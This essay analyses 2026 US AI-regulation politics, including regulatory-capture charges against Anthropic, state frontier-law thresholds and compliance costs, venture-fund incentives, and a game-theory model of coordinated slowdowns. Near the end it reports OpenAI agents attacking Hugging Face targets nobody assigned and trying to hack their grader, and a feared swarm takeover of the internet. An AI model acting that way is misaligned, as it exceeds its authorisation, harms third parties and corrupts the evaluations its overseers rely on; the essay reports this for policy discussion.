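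Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. He had left his post as AI czar in March and now chaired the president's council of science advisers. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the easiest way for the companies to avoid superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and of demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. In his view, lawsuits and market pressure already discipline them. He also questioned the independence of METR, a group that evaluates frontier models.

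Sacks is right that a company needs nobody's permission to slow itself down. But he told several competitors to "agree", and an agreement among competitors could violate antitrust law. His complaint about liability also doesn't fit Anthropic's June framework well, because a developer that complied with federal rules could still be liable under other state law. The complaint would have been a fairer criticism of OpenAI's 2025 requests.

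Product liability is still a demanding alternative for developers, because it falls on the company that made the product and lets courts examine whether the design was defective. Sacks is therefore willing to make developers pay after an accident. a16z would also keep such lawsuits, but in negligence cases it wants judges to give credit for good-faith safeguards suited to a company's size.

Constantin notes that the European Union has made a similar choice, and that from 9 December 2026 it treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, which does not require the victim to prove negligence. But the AI Act already puts duties on the developers of the most capable models, so European developers face both safety rules and strict liability.

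By 16 September, Sacks was describing the alarm about AI as a political ploy. He suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose warnings had helped start the debate (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Even if he was right about the resignation, that would have no bearing on whether the models are dangerous.

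a16z's earlier statements leave little room for the deal that Amodei wanted. The firm supports antitrust exceptions for sharing information about cybercrime, which is much narrower than letting rivals agree on how fast to develop AI, and it distrusts standards that the largest laboratories write together. Earlier in the year, McCune said that Democrats in Congress wanted a safety framework like SB 53's in any federal bill, and Perault replied that a16z would "strongly oppose" it.

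## Would frontier rules shut out smaller competitors?

Andreessen Horowitz's distrust of rules that large laboratories help to write draws on an old argument in economics that industries can shape regulation for their own benefit, which is known as regulatory capture. If a law cost Anthropic and OpenAI little but cost their smaller rivals a great deal, both companies would have a reason to support it even if they thought their models were harmless.

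### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's reply

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in reply to a post by Jack Clark, one of its co-founders. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, and Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) adds an explanation of how the rules would hurt startups. According to the charge, Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily follow, and those rules then eliminate competition from startups and open-source models.

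Outsiders can tell from the laws' text which companies bear the burden, but they cannot determine what Anthropic's executives privately want. Even a company that sincerely fears its own technology could lobby for a rule that ruins its competitors.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) gave the company's full answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from its requirement to publish safety protocols, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of startups, so harming them "makes no sense for us".

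The point about customers is weak because most startups that buy access to Claude are not potential replacements for it, and a company that sells to startups could profit if those startups had fewer suppliers. The exemption is a much better answer. Amodei had made a similar point when Anthropic endorsed the bill, telling reporters that "we don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition" (KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*).

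### How a rule can protect the companies it regulates

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which concludes that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026). Governments can grant an industry favours, including control over who may enter it. A few companies each stand to gain a lot from such a favour, so they lobby hard. The cost is spread over millions of customers, few of whom lose enough to fight back. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson applies this argument to AI and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

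One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938. The board decided which airlines could compete, whereas the FAA, Amodei's model for AI regulation, oversees safety. But a safety agency can also end up deciding who competes if its certificates are expensive enough.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains how a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs, provided the rule hurts competitors more. As competitors cut back or leave the market, the company can charge higher prices. Suppose it sells q units, the rule adds Δc to its average cost, and weaker competition lets it raise its price by Δp. If it still sells the same amount, its profit changes by q(Δp − Δc), so it gains whenever Δp is larger than Δc. For example, if the rule adds one cent to the cost of a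 task but lets the company charge three cents more, the company earns two cents more per task.

A frontier rule would help Anthropic raise its prices only if it hurt the rivals that are keeping those prices down. OpenAI and Google presumably do more to hold them down than any startup does, and both can afford a safety team. Keeping out a future rival could still be worth a lot to Anthropic.

If large laboratories were using frontier rules to shut out smaller competitors, they would probably want low thresholds, so that the law reached small companies. They would prefer duties with a high fixed cost to charges that grow with revenue, because a large company can spread a fixed cost over more sales. They would also want to design the tests.

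### What the laws and proposals say

| Rule or proposal | Training compute | Financial test for the heavier duties | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million, then $3 million |
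| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Over 10^25 operations | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Rises with repeated violations and global revenue; no amount given |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | No figure | No figure | No amount given |

These thresholds are high, whereas the theory predicts low ones. California's definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also count the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large technology company cannot avoid the law by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. A developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing. The law should therefore not cover a startup that adapts another company's model, however capable that model is.

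A company that crosses the compute threshold with less than $500 million in revenue must still report critical safety incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must also publish a short report giving the company's website and a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. This report closely resembles the "nutrition label" that a16z proposed for powerful base models, so a16z would have difficulty arguing that the requirement is a barrier to entry.

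The revenue thresholds have also moved in the startups' favour. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed covering companies with $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending (PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025)). California's SB 53 set its revenue threshold at $500 million, and Anthropic's 2026 framework uses the same figure, adjusted for inflation. New York originally defined large developers by their computing, but Morrison Foerster notes that the March 2026 amendments narrowed the group by switching to California's revenue test.

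Anthropic's framework goes further than the states do. Its compute threshold is ten times lower, and its spending test could cover a well-funded newcomer that could plausibly become a rival to Anthropic. But such a laboratory could afford to comply, and having no customers yet would not make its models safer.

OpenAI's blueprint is harder to assess because it has no numbers. OpenAI says the rules should avoid "unnecessary barriers for startups" and should not lock "today's industry structure into law", but it does not propose a threshold that would put these aims into practice.

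#### How many companies are covered

Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so nobody can make an exact list. The five or so frontier developers that Khan counts are probably OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon easily pass the revenue test and would join them if they had trained a large enough model. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* also says that Anthropic's thresholds cover only a small number of companies. New York may produce the first official count in 2027, when large developers must file ownership statements with the state.

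These companies' behaviour is also evidence against the simplest version of the charge. According to Nolan, Anthropic was the only major laboratory to back SB 53. Any protection the law gave big laboratories from startups would have covered the others too, so their lack of support suggests that they did not think this protection was worth much.

### What a $2 million compliance bill would do

To illustrate how a fixed cost works, suppose that complying with a frontier law costs any company, large or small, $2 million a year for staff, lawyers and an auditor.

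| Company | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, exemption below $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large developer | $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Company just over the threshold | $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Startup | $5 million | 40% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the startup's burden is 4,000 times the large developer's, and the law could easily put it out of business. With the exemption, the startup pays nothing for the heavier duties, and the worst-affected company is one that has just reached $500 million in revenue. That company's burden is 0.4% of revenue, which is still 40 times the large developer's but is unlikely to decide whether the company survives.

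Comparing compliance costs with revenue can also exaggerate the burden. A startup with $5 million in sales that trains a model above 10^26 operations must have raised a great deal from investors. If the training run costs $100 million, a $2 million compliance bill adds 2% to that cost. The 40% figure describes an ordinary startup, which would not come close to the compute threshold.

The state penalties favour large companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold, but only 0.005% for one with $20 billion. Anthropic has proposed revenue-based fines, which would remove this advantage, and this suggests that it is not trying to burden its smaller rivals.

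#### What compliance might really cost

The three statutes contain no estimate of what a developer will spend to comply, and neither laboratory estimates the cost of the duties it proposes. The extra cost for the largest developers is probably low, because they already had voluntary safety policies. A newcomer would have to start from scratch, though it could copy a lot from its competitors' published documents.

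The nearest published figure is for the government's costs. Khan reads a House discussion draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI. She expects computing to be a relatively small part of that, since running a finished model is much cheaper than training one. Experts would be harder to pay for, because they are scarce and the laboratories also want to hire them.

If five developers split that $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for the large developer in the example and 4% for a company at the threshold. The House draft would not require them to pay, but New York already charges large developers a share of its office's costs, and LegiScan lists fees among large developers' duties in Illinois. Splitting such costs in proportion to revenue would avoid most of the problem.

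The security duties in Anthropic's framework could cost more to meet than paperwork requirements. A small laboratory needs much of the same protection as a large one, because a spy could steal the entire model from either. The $2 million example therefore fits the state disclosure laws better than it fits Anthropic's federal plan.

### The toll at the frontier

An exemption for small companies does not fully answer Sacks's objection, because a startup loses it just as it becomes a serious competitor. Khan makes this argument about OpenAI's blueprint, calling its audits and government evaluations a "tollbooth" that a startup meets when it tries to enter the frontier tier. Whether these requirements would keep startups out depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for them, which the blueprint does not settle.

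The cost of complying with the state laws looks affordable. A mandatory test before release could cost more because of the time it takes. Suppose a new laboratory spends $1 billion a year and has to wait 30 days for a result. It will spend about $82 million while it waits, some 40 times the compliance cost in the earlier example. Not all of that money is wasted, since its researchers can keep working, but the laboratory may have nothing to sell, while an established developer can keep selling its previous model.

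OpenAI's rule that a developer may release its model if CAISI misses the deadline would limit this disadvantage. Khan's alternative, a short extension, would still be better for safety, but Congress should recognise that it would hurt startups more. CAISI could reduce that harm by testing a company's first frontier model before updates to models already on sale.

#### Thresholds that reach more companies

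A fixed threshold can also reach more companies over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a threshold set at today's frontier models will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He expects a given capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. He would regulate frontier companies as a whole instead of individual models.

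The revenue test already does part of what Ball wants. A company with $20 million in revenue remains exempt from California's heavier duties, however cheap it becomes to train a model with 10^26 operations. California's $500 million threshold is not adjusted for inflation, but inflation would take many years to make much difference.

Legislators might also lower the threshold deliberately. SB 53 says that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From 2027, after hearing from industry, academics and open-source developers, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether to update the law's definitions, but it cannot change them itself. Anthropic's framework does not say whether the federal agency that reviews its criteria could change them by itself.

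Exempting smaller companies from frontier rules protects competition but can leave dangerous models unregulated. If a company with $50 million in revenue trains a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the harm could be as great as if a large company had trained it. Anthropic's suggestion of a threshold based on what a model can do would cover that company, but it would also bring in more small companies as dangerous capabilities became cheaper to develop. The government could instead pay for a small developer's tests, an expense far smaller than the harm that an exemption could allow.

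#### Influence over the tests

A company could gain more from helping write the tests than from any compliance costs its competitors face. Khan warns that if developers write CAISI's benchmarks, even a neutral law becomes "in effect, an industry regime". She also expects CAISI to hire from the laboratories, because few people elsewhere have the necessary experience. She recommends cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest rules, but the blueprint does not mention specific ones.

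A test can favour one kind of company without mentioning size. For example, a test might pass only developers that can monitor every user and shut off access within an hour. Anthropic and OpenAI could meet that standard, but the developer of an open-weight model would fail because it does not control downloaded copies. Sacks's warning about open-source models is strongest in cases like this. But downloaded models are harder to control, so a test that open models fail more often could be unfair or accurate. Outsiders can tell which only if the testing body publishes its methods and lets others check them.

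Khan wants revisions to binding rules to go through public consultation, with a reason for each change. Startups and open-weight developers could then object before a test took effect. This safeguard would be even more necessary under Google's proposed regulator, which would have developers on its board.

### Evidence on how companies influence AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. In 15 interviews, experts described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence researchers through funding and other support, and nine mentioned companies' control over the information that reaches policymakers. Seven mentioned policymakers'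 deference to high-status companies, and seven mentioned companies' influence over the media.

These numbers reflect what a small group of experts thought was happening, not how often it happened or whether it worked, and the interviews took place before any of the three state laws existed. The interviews are still useful because most of these channels are hard to detect from the text of a statute. For example, a law can have generous exemptions for startups and still leave out problems that companies don't want discussed.

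In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material by comparing how much evidence different groups cited. They used language models to extract the evidence from 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

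Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. But companies can also make their case in private meetings or fund research that others cite. The study counts citations and does not measure whether agencies did what businesses asked. Earlier research that it reviews found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. So companies may persuade regulators without citing much evidence.

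Tran and colleagues also repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule which matches a group's preferences does not by itself prove capture. The warning applies to Anthropic, whose support for SB 53 would make sense whether it wanted to hurt startups or to have its competitors disclose as much as it already did.

### Capture through weak rules

Sacks worries that companies will win rules that are too strict. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly worried instead that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, or would make regulators favor some goals at the expense of others. A large developer may benefit more from avoiding serious duties than from having them imposed on startups as well.

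New York's law fits this second kind of capture better. The state dropped its audit requirement amid strong industry influence, and the 2026 amendments then removed the ban on unsafe releases and cut the penalties. These changes reduced the demands on the largest developers, and the new revenue test excused smaller ones from the heavier duties. Companies that wanted to burden startups would have had little reason to seek that test. Governor Hochul had her own objections to the original bill, so industry pressure may not explain every change.

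Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes the broader accusation that governments are giving up safety rules in a race with other countries partly because this suits "companies seeking freedom from oversight". His argument about motives has the same limitation as Sacks's. Investors and developers may profit from light regulation, but that does not show it is wrong, just as Anthropic's possible gains do not show that the safety rules it supports are unnecessary.

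Some proposals could produce both kinds of capture at once. Ball, who worries about small firms' ability to comply, suggests letting developers opt in to oversight by private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. He wants several bodies to compete under government supervision, with safeguards against a race to the lowest standard. But a16z's objection to certificates that bring legal protection also applies here, and if the standards were lax, the public would get very little safety in return.

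## How a venture fund's interests differ from a laboratory's

Andreessen Horowitz invests mostly in startups, yet it opposes frontier rules that exempt nearly every startup from their heavier duties. This is partly because of how a venture fund makes its money.

### Thirty bets

Suppose a fund invests $10 million in each of thirty startups, for $300 million in all. Each investment has a 1 in 30 chance of returning $900 million and otherwise returns nothing. The expected return is therefore $30 million per startup and $900 million in total, which is three times what the fund invested and comes, on average, from a single startup.

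If a new rule lowers each startup's chance of success to 1 in 40, each stake is worth $22.5 million and the portfolio $675 million. The fund loses $225 million in expected value, even if its companies spend nothing on compliance. If the startups succeed or fail independently, the chance that all thirty fail also rises, from about 36% to 47%.

Real returns can be even more lopsided. Menlo Ventures invested in Anthropic in 2023, when the company had no revenue, and later raised a fund of more than $500 million to invest in Anthropic alone, according to an interview with partner Matt Murphy in *Anthropic早期投资人马特·墨菲复盘零收入阶段投资，称多数大模型实验室难有好结局* (Huxiu, 2026). After Anthropic's share offering, Menlo and another venture firm, Lightspeed, each held about $25 billion of its stock (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Murphy expects most of the 70 or more newer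 model laboratories to end badly.

A fund, by contrast, can lose no more than its stake, because shareholders do not normally have to pay a bankrupt company's debts. Suppose one of the thirty startups has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage to other people and going bankrupt as a result. The expected harm to the public is $50 million, but the fund's expected loss on a $30 million stake is only $30,000. A $1 million safeguard that removed this risk would therefore be worth its cost to the public but not to the fund.

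The fund's backers might see it differently. Murphy recalled asking institutions such as state pension funds for money, and pension funds hold investments across much of the economy that a catastrophe would damage. But the venture fund's managers typically earn their bonuses from the fund's profits, which don't include damage to anyone else's investments.

### Why an exemption is not enough

An exemption for small companies is least useful to a venture fund's most successful startup, which is the one that matters most to the fund. If the fund still owns 10% of that startup when the stake reaches $900 million, the company is worth $9 billion and may well be too large to qualify.

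Even then, the direct cost is small. If the winner pays the $2 million a year assumed in the earlier compliance example, and buyers deduct ten years of that cost from its price, the company loses $20 million of its $9 billion value, and the fund's share of that loss is $2 million. Most startups will never train a frontier model, so they would not pay this cost. If a rule cut the odds of success from 1 in 30 to 1 in 40 for only one of the thirty companies, the fund would lose $7.5 million in expected value, compared with $225 million if the odds fell for all thirty, so a frontier rule would seriously damage a fund only if it also hurt startups it does not cover.

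It could do that through the models they build on. Exempting a startup does not help if the rule stops a larger company from publishing the open-weight model the startup uses. Andreessen Horowitz's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a submission to the federal government, describes the firm as a leading investor in open-source AI developers and argues that closed systems entrench large companies because customers find it expensive to switch. Murphy thinks developers start with the best model available and look for savings once their product has grown, and he guesses that open-weight models may end up with 20% to 30% of the market. A fund with many growing software companies would lose from a ban on such models. That is a reason to oppose a power to block releases or a compulsory test before release, but the laws in California, New York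 and Illinois let a developer publish any model if it makes the required disclosures.

A fund also needs buyers for its companies. In August 2026, SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor, and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The deals were worth more than $8 billion to a16z, according to The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza*. Rules that made large AI companies less profitable, or more cautious about acquisitions, could lower the prices they pay for startups. A fund that speaks for "Little Tech" therefore has some interest in large tech companies doing well.

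Delay also lowers a venture fund's annual return. Funds usually have to return their investors' money within about ten years. A fund that triples its money in eight years earns 14.7% a year, but if a rule delays the sale of its investments by two years and the sale price stays the same, the return falls to 11.6%. The benefits of a safety rule may also arrive after the fund has closed. This time pressure is weaker for the most successful companies, whose investors can often wait. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* reports that at least four venture firms were in line to make at least ten times their money on Anthropic.

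Fear of wider rules in the future probably explains more of the opposition to the existing state laws. A law that covers five developers has little effect on a fund today, but it establishes that government may regulate how companies build AI, and a later legislature could lower the threshold or extend the duties to other products. Opposing the current laws is a way to make that less likely. Andreessen Horowitz could lose a lot if the rules were extended. The investments that Johnston criticises include AI companion apps, gambling platforms and financial technology companies, all of which could attract regulators even if they never train a frontier model.

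The same reasoning can also favor a frontier law. An accident at one laboratory could turn the public against AI in general, and owning thirty companies does not protect a fund from a crackdown on all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an accident that leads to such a crackdown and cuts every startup's odds to 1 in 40. The fund's expected loss is $22.5 million. A frontier law that halved the chance of the accident would save the fund $11.25 million, which is more than the $7.5 million it would lose if the law badly hurt one of its companies. A purely selfish fund might well support a frontier law if it thought the law would work and stay narrow, and much of the disagreement is over those two conditions.

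### A laboratory has one bet

An accident that destroyed Anthropic would cost a fund with a $10 million stake at most $10 million. It would cost Anthropic's shareholders everything they have in the company, which Dina valued at $1.6 trillion at the end of its first week of trading. At that valuation, a 1% chance of such an accident is an expected loss of $16 billion. A safety programme costing hundreds of millions of dollars a year is cheap if it removes much of that risk.

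Failures short of a catastrophe can also hurt a laboratory. A PitchBook analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expected failures by AI agents to hurt shareholders through lawsuits, tighter regulation, security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. When customers leave a laboratory, it loses their business, but a diversified fund can hope they will move to another company in its portfolio.

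*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue, so Anthropic needs to keep growing and can't withstand a long interruption to its sales.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to want predictable rules. President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using its technology, and in June the government restricted Claude Fable 5. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that he expected the June dispute to end within days, "and then in six weeks it'll happen again". A statute that listed violations and provided for a quick court hearing would be easier to plan around. It would also bind rivals, whose accidents could damage Anthropic's business.

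Still, a laboratory does not take into account all the harm it might do. Its shareholders have limited liability too. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned shareholders that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If the damage exceeded what the company and its insurers could pay, the victims would bear the rest. Because its risk is concentrated, a laboratory has a stronger reason than a fund to prevent an accident, but its reason is still weaker than the public's.

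### Whether holdings predict positions

If financial interest decided these positions, investors in the laboratories that want binding rules should be more supportive of those rules. Andreessen Horowitz is a good test because it owns part of several AI developers. Fundable's investor database entry *Andreessen Horowitz* lists about 1,600 investments, and the notable ones it names include OpenAI, xAI, Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence, but not Anthropic.

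According to funding announcements, the firm led a round for Mistral in December 2023, invested in xAI in May 2024 and in Safe Superintelligence that September, and led a round for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025. In March 2026 it helped lead OpenAI's $122 billion round, which valued the company at $852 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI closes record-breaking $122B funding round that brings its valuation to $852B* (2026).

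These dates make a simple version of the theory hard to defend. When Musk said in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, a16z had owned part of his company xAI for three months and was lobbying against the bill. OpenAI also opposed the bill, but by 2026 it had come to support binding frontier rules, while a16z had not.

Anthropic's investors also disagree with one another. Joe Lonsdale, who founded the venture firm 8VC, told a Reuters event in September that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing was "very dangerous" and could produce an oligopoly, but also that he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic. He is a small investor, according to Brock's *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* (2026). Reid Hoffman, whose firm also invested in Anthropic, had defended it against a similar charge from Sacks. Google is a far larger shareholder, with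 13.7% after the offering according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), and has a narrower plan for regulation than Anthropic does.

| Investor | Holding | Position on regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Andreessen Horowitz | OpenAI, xAI and others | Opposes safety frameworks that OpenAI now supports |
| Joe Lonsdale | Small stake in Anthropic | Calls Anthropic's and OpenAI's push "very dangerous" |
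| Reid Hoffman | Anthropic, through Greylock | Defends Anthropic's conduct; has not endorsed a particular law |
| Vinod Khosla | OpenAI, through his firm | Has argued against open-sourcing frontier models |
| Google | 13.7% of Anthropic | Wants an industry-funded regulator with confidential audits |

Knowing that someone owns shares in a laboratory therefore tells you little about which rules they want. But five investors are a small sample, and ownership may still shape an investor's views when much of their wealth depends on one laboratory. Lonsdale's stake is small, and a16z has about 1,600 investments. The firm can also own stakes in competing companies. Stan (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe*, reported that the Justice Department was asking whether its partners sat on the boards of rival AI companies. An investor with stakes in rival companies has no strong reason to adopt one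 laboratory's politics.

Investors also can't easily change a laboratory's politics. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that is intended to have no financial stake in the company and has the power to elect most of the board. A company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Investors who disliked Anthropic's lobbying could complain or sell their shares, but they couldn't vote to end it.

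### Whether investors mean what they say

Investors may also oppose frontier rules because they think the rules are bad for the country. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to startups and described American technological supremacy as equal in importance to any other political issue. Someone who believes that startups keep the United States ahead of China has a reason to oppose these rules even if they own no shares. People with that belief may also be more likely to become venture capitalists, so a link between investors' portfolios and their opinions would not show that the portfolios shaped the opinions.

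Masnick offers a less flattering explanation, that Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump in 2024 for access and power. As evidence, he cites their complaints that they could not get a meeting with President Biden and that the head of the securities regulator had ignored at least half a dozen requests. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that top White House officials considering moves on AI now regularly call the firm before any other outsider. But people seek access both to protect their money and to promote their beliefs, so seeking it doesn't show which motive drives a16z.

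Better evidence would come from cases where the motives conflict, such as the use of Chinese open-weight models. Startups save money by using good free models from any country, but someone who believes in American supremacy has reason to worry about depending on Chinese ones. If Congress proposed barring American companies from using them, an investor who supported the ban at its own companies' expense would show that its concern about China was sincere. Opposing the ban would prove less, because an investor could sincerely think that cheap models help America compete.

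Investors with most of their money in one laboratory would provide another test. Menlo's special fund owned only Anthropic, so its interests were much closer to the company's than Lonsdale's are. Financial interest would look like the better explanation if investors like that consistently favoured binding rules and diversified firms consistently opposed them. Belief would look like the better explanation if both groups were as divided as Lonsdale and Hoffman.

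Andreessen Horowitz has suggested a third test, though for a different purpose. In its 2025 submission, the firm asked the government to fund research on how proposed rules affect startups compared with established companies, and to measure costs and benefits "before mandating" anything. With California's law in force, researchers can begin to check whether it has reduced the number of startups there that raise money or train models. If they find no effect after several years, an investor who objected only for the startups' sake should drop the objection, but that finding would give no reason to do so to an investor who was worried about the next, wider law.

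## Why frontier developers disagree with one another

Every frontier developer has a reason to want rules that prevent accidents, because a disastrous accident would cost a laboratory's shareholders far more than it would cost a diversified fund. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The heads of three rival laboratories broadly agreed within a day, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued publicly against a coordinated slowdown that same week. Their disagreement could come from what they believe about the danger, how far ahead or behind their companies are, how those companies make money, who controls them, or what their staff will tolerate.

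### A game with two companies

Suppose two evenly matched companies each choose whether to race or slow down. The numbers measure profit and safety together, and higher is better.

| | Company B races | Company B slows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Company A races** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 0 |
| **Company A slows** | A gets 0, B gets 4 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the laboratories that July.

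A law that made both companies slow down would raise each company's payoff from 2 to 3. A company can therefore, without hypocrisy, want the law and still refuse to slow down before it passes.

Suppose that B values joint slowing at only 1. The law would cost B a point, so B lobbies against it. No one can tell from B's lobbying why it values slowing so little. Say each point is worth $10 billion, slowing down costs a company $20 billion in lost growth, and a catastrophe would cost it $1 trillion. If the company thinks the law would cut the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points, the extra safety is worth $30 billion and the company gains $10 billion overall. If it thinks the cut would be only one percentage point, it loses $10 billion. But a company that expects a cut of three percentage points would also lose $10 billion if slowing cost it $40 billion, perhaps because it was behind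 and needed to catch up.

Real companies face this choice repeatedly, which makes a voluntary deal possible. Suppose both agree to slow down, and that if either is caught cheating, both race from then on. A company that cheats gains one point in the first round and loses one in every later round. If a point in the next round is worth δ points today, keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating when δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, so δ must be at least 0.5. If the other company takes two rounds to notice, the cheater gains a point in each of them, and δ must be at least about 0.71.

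A deal is therefore easier to keep when companies can detect cheating quickly. It fails if one company thinks a short period of faster development would give it an unbeatable lead, because that company would no longer care about later rounds of competition. AI that builds better AI might offer such a lead.

### Slowing alone and slowing together

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Frontier Voices' *What the people building frontier AI actually said* describes the old pledge as a promise never to train a model without safety guarantees. In its November statement, the Center for AI Safety cited the change as evidence against the company. In the game, a company that promises to slow down alone gets a payoff of 0 if nobody follows, so even one that cares a lot about safety might withdraw the promise. A company that cared only about money would withdraw it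 too, so the decision is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. It had already stopped promising to slow down alone. Asking for a way to slow down together is what the game predicts for a company that values joint slowing at 3.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which alarmed him. The agents had gone after targets nobody had told them to attack, and had tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly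 aligned, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult.
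3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking only the first step, letting evaluators in, on its own. This is fairly safe to do alone because it does not make a company fall behind its competitors. It would also help rivals notice sooner if a company broke a later agreement.

The third step limits what the other two can achieve. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. But he also says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. If the lead is shorter than a year, American companies cannot safely delay for as long as he wants without China's agreement.

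#### What the other chief executives agreed to

Musk replied first, posting "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared (Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He made no commitment in the post. Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but that "the details need working through". His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was similarly cautious and called the idea worth considering, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

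OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". He expected progress to remain rapid but thought it should be slower than it could be, because monitoring and demonstrating safety are expensive. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) listed only OpenAI and Anthropic as committed to embedded evaluators.

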